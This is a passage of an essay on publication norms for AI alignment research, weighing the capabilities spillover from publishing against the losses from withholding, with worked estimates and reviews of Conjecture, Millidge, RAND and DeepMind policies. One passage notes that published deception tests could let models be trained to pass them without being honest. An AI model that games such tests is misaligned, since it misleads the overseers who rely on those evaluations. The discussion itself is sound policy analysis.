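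- Hiring ten times as many people won't make conceptual research go ten times as fast, and many of the new people will need training.
- Convincing other scientists can take decades, as it did with evolution and plate tectonics.
- A researcher who can reproduce a failure may still not know how to fix it, or may find that the only fix is to start again with another design.

Byrnes's two views are consistent because he thinks researchers have other useful work to do first. But waiting will do the most damage when X affects which design developers should choose, or when the work that depends on X is slow and theoretical.

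The harm from publishing an idea early depends on what else AGI requires. Suppose developers need three ideas, which other people will find in two, five and eight years. If people can search for all three at once, publishing the two-year idea today does not bring AGI closer, because developers still have to wait for the eight-year one. Alignment researchers would meanwhile have two extra years to work with the two-year idea. Publishing the eight-year idea today would bring AGI forward by three years. If people must find each idea before they can look for the next, publishing any of them early brings AGI closer.

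Byrnes himself thinks it is very difficult to guess which bottlenecks will come in what order, so an author usually can't tell which kind of idea she has. That makes Byrnes's claim that withholding X is a "clear win" too confident.

### How strong a case publication needs

Some people think researchers should have to justify publishing, however well withholding might work. The most moderate of them is Soares, who asks for secrecy only if the research succeeds. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thinks secrecy would hinder the growth it needs. But he expects that research good enough to make a real difference to safety would produce serious capabilities gains before it solved the safety problem, so researchers would have to stop publishing before those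 gains arrived. He would welcome a network across organisations whose members shared findings freely with each other and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

His plan requires researchers to recognise in advance when their work is about to become dangerous. He may also underestimate how much is lost through secrecy. One commenter argued that interpretability consists partly of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could easily inspect their models by then.

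On Christiano's figures, if this made dangerous systems arrive six months sooner, and each lost month did ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the tools would have to be worth five years of the whole field's work to make up for it. The commenter's point about how tools improve is still valid, but the trade would be much easier to defend if the acceleration were a few weeks.

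A commenter on *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* doubted that vetting and security could keep a determined government out of a private network. If that is right, the network might still slow down ordinary companies, but governments could get the findings while most alignment researchers outside it could not.

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went much further than Soares and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. Leake argues that alignment researchers need to succeed before capabilities researchers do, not as fast as possible, so an author should ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities. Leake thinks very little research passes this test, because the people trying to build powerful AI outnumber those trying to align it and have more resources. On this view, it is a mistake to publish a result that helps capabilities even slightly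 more than alignment.

The number of people in each field matters less than Leake suggests. If a paper makes researchers in both fields 1% more productive, both fields move 1% faster, whatever their size. If Christiano's guess about the harm of a lost month is right, that paper would do ten times as much harm as good. To be worth publishing, a paper would have to speed up alignment more than ten times as much as capabilities. Some papers probably do, since most capabilities researchers would never use them, but a generally useful training method might not.

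One critic of Leake imagined every safety researcher switching to capabilities research. Since more than ten times as many people already work on capabilities, the switch would speed up that work by less than 10%. The critic argued that if ending publication halved the speed of safety research, the loss would be much larger than the gain.

The comparison is incomplete because it ignores how much each month is worth. Over a year, a 10% acceleration in capabilities is about 1.2 months, compared with six months of safety progress. If a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the harm is 12 and the good is 6, so ending publication would be right. But those figures assume that safety researchers advance capabilities as much by accident as they could on purpose. If they advance them only a tenth as much, as Christiano guessed, the harm is 1.2,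 and publishing is clearly better.

Other critics said that capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can test and mainly need to know which ones work. If so, a careful experiment showing that a method works on large models deserves more caution than a speculative forum post, which does little harm.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* sets the highest standard of proof for advancing capabilities for the sake of alignment: "The case should be overwhelming." Miotti and co-authors compare advancing capabilities to theft and murder, which most people think could sometimes be necessary, but only on very strong evidence. They add that a single group can advance capabilities without asking anyone else, so it will happen too often. Shah replied that he would rather see people argue that the harm outweighs the benefit than talk about burdens of proof.

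The standard of overwhelming evidence is meant for deliberate capabilities work and would be a poor rule for alignment papers. Hardly anyone could offer such evidence about a paper's effects before publishing it, so the standard would lead to withholding nearly every paper. That would make sense if publishing a harmful paper were far worse than withholding a good one. The comparison with theft assumes something similar. It also relies on the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which is less persuasive when both choices put the same people at risk.

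### Harm from publishing that nobody sees

Critics can connect the RLHF papers to ChatGPT, but much of the harm from publishing could be as hard to see as the loss from withholding.

If a thousand papers each brought dangerous systems forward by an hour, together they would bring them forward by about six weeks, even if the effects didn't compound. Nobody could trace the result to any one paper. A programmer might read an idea, forget where it came from and use it in a company's private code. *Consider keeping your threat models private* also raises the possibility that developers will train models on public descriptions of new ways AI could cause harm. It acknowledges that researchers outside the leading groups would find it harder to work on those threats if everyone discussed them in private.

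Six weeks might not be a loss if AI systems do much of the research in the period before AGI, as a commenter on *Endgame safety for AGI* expected. If that period began while there were three leading developers, one of them focused on safety, perhaps a third of the automated research would be about safety. Two years later, there might be more developers who cared little about safety, and the share might fall to an eighth. An earlier start could then be better, though the commenter admitted that this relies on several doubtful assumptions, including that such systems could do useful alignment research.

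In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that alignment research can do harm even if it doesn't make any model more capable. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves it. An "illegible" problem is obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may overlook it and deploy the system anyway. Solving the legible problems can therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

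A published fix for a well-known flaw might appear six months before a company would have found its own. If the company was waiting for a fix, it deploys six months sooner, and researchers have six fewer months to find a flaw nobody has noticed. If it would have deployed anyway, the fix just makes the system safer.

Commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that people with the wrong incentives can fail to notice even obvious problems. The contract is only one case, and companies do sometimes hold back a model because of a known fault. Dai's argument probably applies to only some deployments, so an author would need to know how a particular company makes its decisions.

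Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid a clear improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that capabilities researchers could use the same defense, by saying that everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. That difference is real, but Dai is right that harm from either alignment or capabilities research also depends on someone deploying the system too early.

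Dai's argument counts against work on obvious problems and in favour of publicising obscure ones, so it doesn't support secrecy in general. He thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and researchers can hardly do that without telling people about the problem. In the same discussion, someone claimed that fear of advancing capabilities has held back progress on illegible problems more than it has slowed capabilities. Another person suspected the opposite, and admitted that either claim would be difficult to study without bias.

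Anyone who adds an allowance for forgone research should therefore also add one for unseen harm from publishing. Christiano's estimate already includes small accelerations, because it covers every safety researcher's contribution to capabilities. It doesn't clearly include Dai's effect, since a company can deploy a model sooner without making it more capable.

The unseen harm from publishing is easier to study than the unseen harm from withholding. Once a paper is public, other researchers can count the capabilities papers that cite it, or train models with and without its method. A company's records might show whether it was waiting for a fix. Outsiders can't do any of this while a paper stays private.

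Unseen harm from publishing doesn't attract blame either. An author who mainly fears criticism will be most careful with a paper that critics could easily connect to a famous product. She has much less reason to worry about a paper that speeds up AI development by an hour, on top of the speedup from a thousand others, even if those papers together do more damage.

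## Publication and funding rules that count both costs

A publication rule can counteract omission bias and fear of blame if it requires someone to estimate what the field would lose if a finding were withheld, record the estimate and revisit it later. Most of the rules that researchers and organisations have proposed or adopted for risky findings include a careful assessment of the danger of publishing them, but few include a comparable assessment of the losses from withholding them.

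### Advice for interpretability researchers

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) whether publishing interpretability findings might advance capabilities faster than alignment. Most of the benefits of publishing that they listed, such as follow-on work, feedback and new recruits, are lost when findings are withheld. They added that researchers check their work more carefully when they expect others to read it.

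They then described three kinds of spillover. An attempt to make a model easier to understand might also make it more capable. A finding might give a capabilities researcher an idea, as induction heads did for the designers of H3. Or better tools might let developers see sooner whether a change to a model has worked, and so try more changes. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no examples of the first kind and only two papers of the second. But they thought interpretability might be too immature to help anyone much, and expected its usefulness for capabilities to grow in proportion to its usefulness for alignment.

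*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". It counts developers' informal analysis as interpretability, so the two accounts partly differ in what they mean by the word.

If harm grows in proportion to benefit, a finding's importance doesn't affect whether it should be published. If the harm is always half the benefit, for example, publishing a minor finding is worthwhile and publishing a major one is even more so. Extra caution about major findings makes sense only if harm grows faster than benefit. Hobbhahn and Chan gave some reason to expect this by pointing out that a foundational insight can change how developers design and train models. They thought probing, which trains a simple detector on a model's internal activity, was less risky.

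They recommended being cautious by default, deciding how wide an audience the work needs, and weighing the trade-off for each project. They advised researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior, and said people doing a first project without a mentor shouldn't worry much. They also warned that a few decisions will account for most of the impact, so an author who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

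It makes sense to keep some tests for deception unpublished, even if publishing them wouldn't advance capabilities. If researchers publish all of them, developers might train models to pass the tests without making the models honest.

The people consulted disagreed. One thought researchers should publish almost all interpretability work. Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Another wanted organisations to agree on confidentiality rules before a breakthrough made them urgent.

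An author who follows Hobbhahn and Chan's advice will consider both costs. But she doesn't have to record her reasoning, so neither she nor anyone else can check it later.

### Millidge's four conditions

Millidge would start from openness. He thinks people should call an idea hazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence that:

1. it advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference;
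2. it works on real systems at scale;
3. the machine-learning community does not already know it;
4. there is no reason to expect it to affect safety and capabilities differently.

He explains the fourth condition as meaning that the idea is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety, which is stricter than the original wording. An idea that helped both fields equally would meet the original wording but not his explanation. Under his explanation, hardly any alignment finding could count as hazardous, however much it helped capabilities.

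The first three conditions address mistakes that Millidge had seen people make, such as overrating untested ideas or failing to search the literature. The second condition is hard for a small team to check, because testing an idea at scale is expensive and amounts to capabilities research. The team might therefore publish an idea it couldn't afford to test, and a large company could then test it.

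Millidge warns readers to use common sense, and he would generally keep a completely new technique private if it made training a hundred times faster. For ordinary ideas, he assumes that secrecy usually does more harm than good, so nobody has to estimate the harm from publishing or withholding a particular idea.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

The alignment company Conjecture took a much more cautious approach in 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only certain groups may know about a private one.

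Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, coordinates the system and has access to every project. When a project starts, he and its leader choose its level. They discuss what the project covers, what is already written down, who knows about it and who should. They don't have to discuss what outside researchers would lose.

Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. A project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. A private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. This rule goes further than MIRI's 2018 default of non-disclosure because it gives every member a veto over publication.

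Conjecture defended the restrictions with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. This is a good reason to tell fewer people, but it doesn't show how much harm a leak would do or how much the restrictions hurt the research. Conjecture acknowledged that sharing makes alignment researchers more effective, and that most ideas are valuable only because they stimulate other people's thinking. But it didn't require staff to consider these benefits for individual projects.

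The penalties are also one-sided, because an employee who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job but nobody is penalised for keeping a harmless result secret. One commenter warned that consulting outsiders could lengthen a decision from days to months, and proposed deadlines, such as five working days for the coordinator to give an opinion on changing a project's level. Deadlines would reduce the harm from delay even if nobody measured it.

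Conjecture already keeps a document for every secret or private project listing who knows about it, and staff review these lists each quarter. Staff could also record why each project is restricted and what the downsides might be, then use the quarterly review to reconsider its level of secrecy.

### One finding under two rules

Suppose a team finds a way to detect when a language model gives an answer that its internal activity marks as false. The same analysis identifies parts of the model that do almost nothing, and removing them makes a small model 15% cheaper to run. Nobody has published either result, and the team hasn't tested a large model.

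Conjecture would keep the project secret because cheaper models could conceivably speed up capabilities. The team could agree to share the detector with selected groups, but would need further approval to publish it. Under Millidge's conditions, the team could publish everything immediately, since it has no evidence that the saving holds at scale.

Suppose the team tests a large model and the saving holds. The finding probably meets Millidge's first three conditions, but the detector clearly matters for safety. If the fourth condition covers only pure capabilities work, the team could still publish everything. At Conjecture, this result would strengthen the case for secrecy.

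Neither rule requires the team to estimate the effects. Suppose publishing both results would bring alignment research forward by 14 days and dangerous systems forward by two. If, as Christiano guessed, accelerating dangerous systems by a day does ten times as much harm as a day of alignment progress does good, the harm equals 20 days of alignment progress, and the team should withhold the combined result. If publishing the detector alone would still bring alignment research forward by 12 days but dangerous systems by only half a day, the harm falls to five days, and the team should publish the detector.

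Millidge's conditions could lead to the same decision if the team treated the two results as separate ideas, because the cost saving concerns only capabilities. Conjecture's staff could also reach that decision, but only after every member and most of the outsiders had agreed.

### When disclosure helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research that people could deliberately misuse helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result themselves or can't use it. Defenders gain most if the result is new to them and an effective, affordable defence exists.

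Software flaws often meet those conditions. A company can usually fix one within weeks and update its customers' computers automatically, so disclosure often helps defenders once the company has had time to prepare. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and owners could fully fix the problem only by replacing the locking system.

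AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are also hard to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. A software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing computer security research.

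They expected publication to help most the actors who could use a result but not discover it. This suggests that developers just behind the leaders would gain most from capabilities spillovers, because the leaders might already know the result and hobbyists couldn't use it. Publishing could then intensify competition without directly making the first dangerous system arrive sooner.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only one loss from withholding research, the protection defenders could have built. They deliberately left out broader benefits, such as scientific progress, and said their analysis should be only one input to a decision about publication norms.

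They also excluded the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They thought a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. That makes sense for a general norm, but an organisation estimating the loss from one delay has to consider when others published, because much of the loss ends then.

### Between full release and silence

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed out that researchers can vary what they release, when they release it and who receives it.

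Researchers can publish a result but withhold the code or the trained model. Readers can then criticise the idea, though they will find the result harder to reproduce. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that highly capable groups can often recreate the code from a paper, so withholding it mostly hinders less capable groups. Withholding code therefore does little to slow the leading developers, whose progress matters most for timelines.

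Researchers can also delay publication. In 2019 OpenAI released a small version of its GPT-2 language model and waited about eight months before releasing the full one, because it feared malicious use. A fixed delay limits how long other researchers go without the work, but it also limits how long the protection against misuse lasts.

Finally, they can restrict the audience. Hobbhahn and Chan described four steps: a document shared with trusted colleagues, a post on an alignment forum, a public preprint, and a conference paper. They thought most of the direct benefit to alignment came from a small community working on similar topics. If so, a restricted release could preserve much of that benefit, but it would exclude newcomers and outside critics.

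A case from biology shows how outside checks can correct a mistaken fear. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2013 discovery of what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. The discoverers reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They published their findings without the genetic sequence, to make the toxin harder for others to produce.

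The secrecy also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their tests contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues took this as evidence that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. Sharing with a few qualified laboratories from the start might have exposed the error sooner without making the sequence public.

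### Review before publication

Machine-learning researchers supported some form of review well before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, run in September and October 2019, of people with papers at two leading conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 completed at least part of the survey. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it.

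Even so, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. These answers are seven years old, so they are weak evidence of what researchers want today, but they suggest that people can support both review and open publication of methods.

In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) set out a more detailed review for biosecurity, which they designed for the Meselson Center at RAND, a US research organisation. They tried out the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some RAND projects, but the framework had not been peer reviewed when they released it.

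A research team completes a short form with its proposal, which takes up to half an hour, and a longer one after the project begins, which takes about an hour. The team repeats both at the end of the project, before publication. If it expects to produce hazardous information, it must describe the possible harm and the benefits that people could lose if it dropped the research or restricted the results.

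The team also scores the likelihood and severity of harm from 1 to 5. It uses the scores to help choose one of four courses: proceed freely, publish without hazardous details, share only with selected people, or do not do the research. Atanda and colleagues give the example of a project with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2, which the team could publish without its methods or sensitive data.

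The benefits have no score, so a very useful project and a trivial one start with the same recommendation if their risks are equal, although the organisation's leaders consider benefits when they make the final decision. Atanda and colleagues also warn that their lowest likelihood category can include probabilities as different as 0.01% and 1%. A version for alignment research could avoid both problems by estimating the expected harm and benefit directly, though the figures would be less certain.

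| Rule | Must anyone estimate the loss from withholding? | Must anyone record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Authors should weigh it, roughly | No |
| Millidge | No | No |
| Conjecture | No | No, but the company lists who knows about each secret project |
| Shevlane and Dafoe | Only the loss to defenders | No |
| Atanda and colleagues | Yes, in words but not as a score | Yes, on the form; a log of decisions is optional |

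### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Reports about Google DeepMind show how a company can withhold safety findings for reasons unrelated to spillover. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* investigation in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, several people had to approve each paper, and "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. The main reason for these restrictions was to stop competitors from benefiting.

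Such an embargo also delays capabilities spillovers, whatever its purpose. But DeepMind reportedly went further and blocked a paper suggesting that its Gemini model was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also says the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse. Comparing two models' safety probably does little to help anyone build a stronger one, so concern about spillovers would be a poor reason to block the paper.

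In a less clear case, DeepMind reportedly also stopped a paper on security flaws in ChatGPT, partly because it might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind told reporters that the company doesn't block security research and gives other companies time to fix flaws before it publishes. That is a good safety reason for a delay, but only until the flaw is fixed. An outsider who knew when the flaw was fixed and when the paper was published could partly check which reason mattered.

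The restrictions may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported on data from Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work. DeepMind's loss of staff to rivals worsened around the time it tightened its rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made the company less attractive. But people also leave for money or more interesting projects. Even if the rules caused some departures, the field loses less than DeepMind does, because most of these researchers carry on working elsewhere.

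In August 2026, Google announced it was moving 90 people who assess the risks of its models out of DeepMind and into the division responsible for lobbying and public policy. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), some of them worried about losing independence and access to developers. Their head, Helen King, said the company would continue to support publication outside Google. A yearly count of the papers the team submitted, delayed and published would show whether it did.

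Other organisations have given safety reasons for their policies. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. Not publishing also keeps useful methods from its competitors, so we can't tell from the policy alone which reason matters more. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, said in 2024 that it would keep details of its tests confidential to prevent manipulation. Hobbhahn and Chan make a similar argument for holding some tests in reserve.

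Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might use the danger of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. They thought established procedures and institutions could help prevent this. One simple procedure would be to record the commercial and safety reasons for each publication delay separately and let someone with no stake in the laboratory's products read the record.

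### Making the loss visible

An organisation could log each withheld finding, estimate both costs in writing, set a date for review, and later compare its estimates with what happened.

| Measure | What people have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Log of withheld work | Conjecture lists who knows about each secret project | Recording the reason for secrecy and its likely cost |
| Written estimate | RAND has tried questions about lost benefits on some of its projects | Estimating both costs of an alignment finding in the same units |
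| Review date | DeepMind has reportedly used a six-month embargo; US secrecy orders on patents normally expire after a year unless renewed | Requiring a new justification to keep an alignment finding private |
| Later scoring | Other laboratories retested the botulinum toxin, though not as part of a plan to evaluate secrecy | Routinely comparing withheld findings with what others publish |

The entry for the lie detector might include estimates that publication would bring alignment forward by 12 days and dangerous systems forward by half a day, and that there is a 30% chance someone else will publish the method within a year. It would also list who made the decision and set a review in six months. The figures would be guesses, but a colleague could challenge them, and the author could compare them with later events.

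The forecasts of whether someone else will publish a finding are the easiest to score. If an organisation gives each of twenty findings a 30% chance of appearing elsewhere within a year, it should expect about six to appear. If fourteen do, it is probably overestimating how original its ideas are. Reviewers could then check how much alignment researchers and capabilities researchers used the fourteen published versions, and compare this with the original estimates.

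They would learn much less about the other six. Those findings might be the most original, and therefore the most useful or the most dangerous. A few findings may also account for most of the value, so a good average score could hide one serious mistake. How people use a result published in 2027 also doesn't show exactly what would have happened if the organisation had published it in 2026.

A review date can also become a formality. US agencies can renew a patent secrecy order every year, and officials who fear blame have a reason to keep renewing it. A stronger rule would release a finding automatically unless someone wrote a new justification for withholding it. This rule would be unwise for the most dangerous results, because one could be released by mistake if someone missed the deadline.

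A log describing every dangerous idea would be a greater security hazard than Conjecture's lists of who knows about each project, which Conjecture itself called a minor one. Staff could keep the descriptions offline and give reviewers only the dates, reasons and estimates. Atanda and colleagues suggest publishing anonymous case summaries or totals, which would let outsiders see how often an organisation withholds work without learning what it withheld.

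Staff might also avoid the log, because if a withheld method could have prevented an accident, the entry would show who had kept it private. This would make the blame for withholding more like the blame for publishing, but it would also give staff a reason to leave drafts in a folder and never formally decide whether to publish. The organisation could reduce this problem by logging every finished project still unpublished after, say, six months, whatever the reason.

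The paperwork would be a small burden compared with the harm from a serious mistake. If the forms for each project took an hour and a half, as RAND's initial forms do, a hundred projects would take 150 hours, or about a month of one person's work. The process would be worthwhile if it prevented one wrong decision that would have set the field back by more than those 150 hours.

Funders could start more easily than research organisations, because they already have a dated description of every project they refuse. They would need to record when spillover was the main reason for a refusal, what they thought the project could achieve and what they funded instead. If another funder later supported the project, the original funder could compare the results with its forecast.
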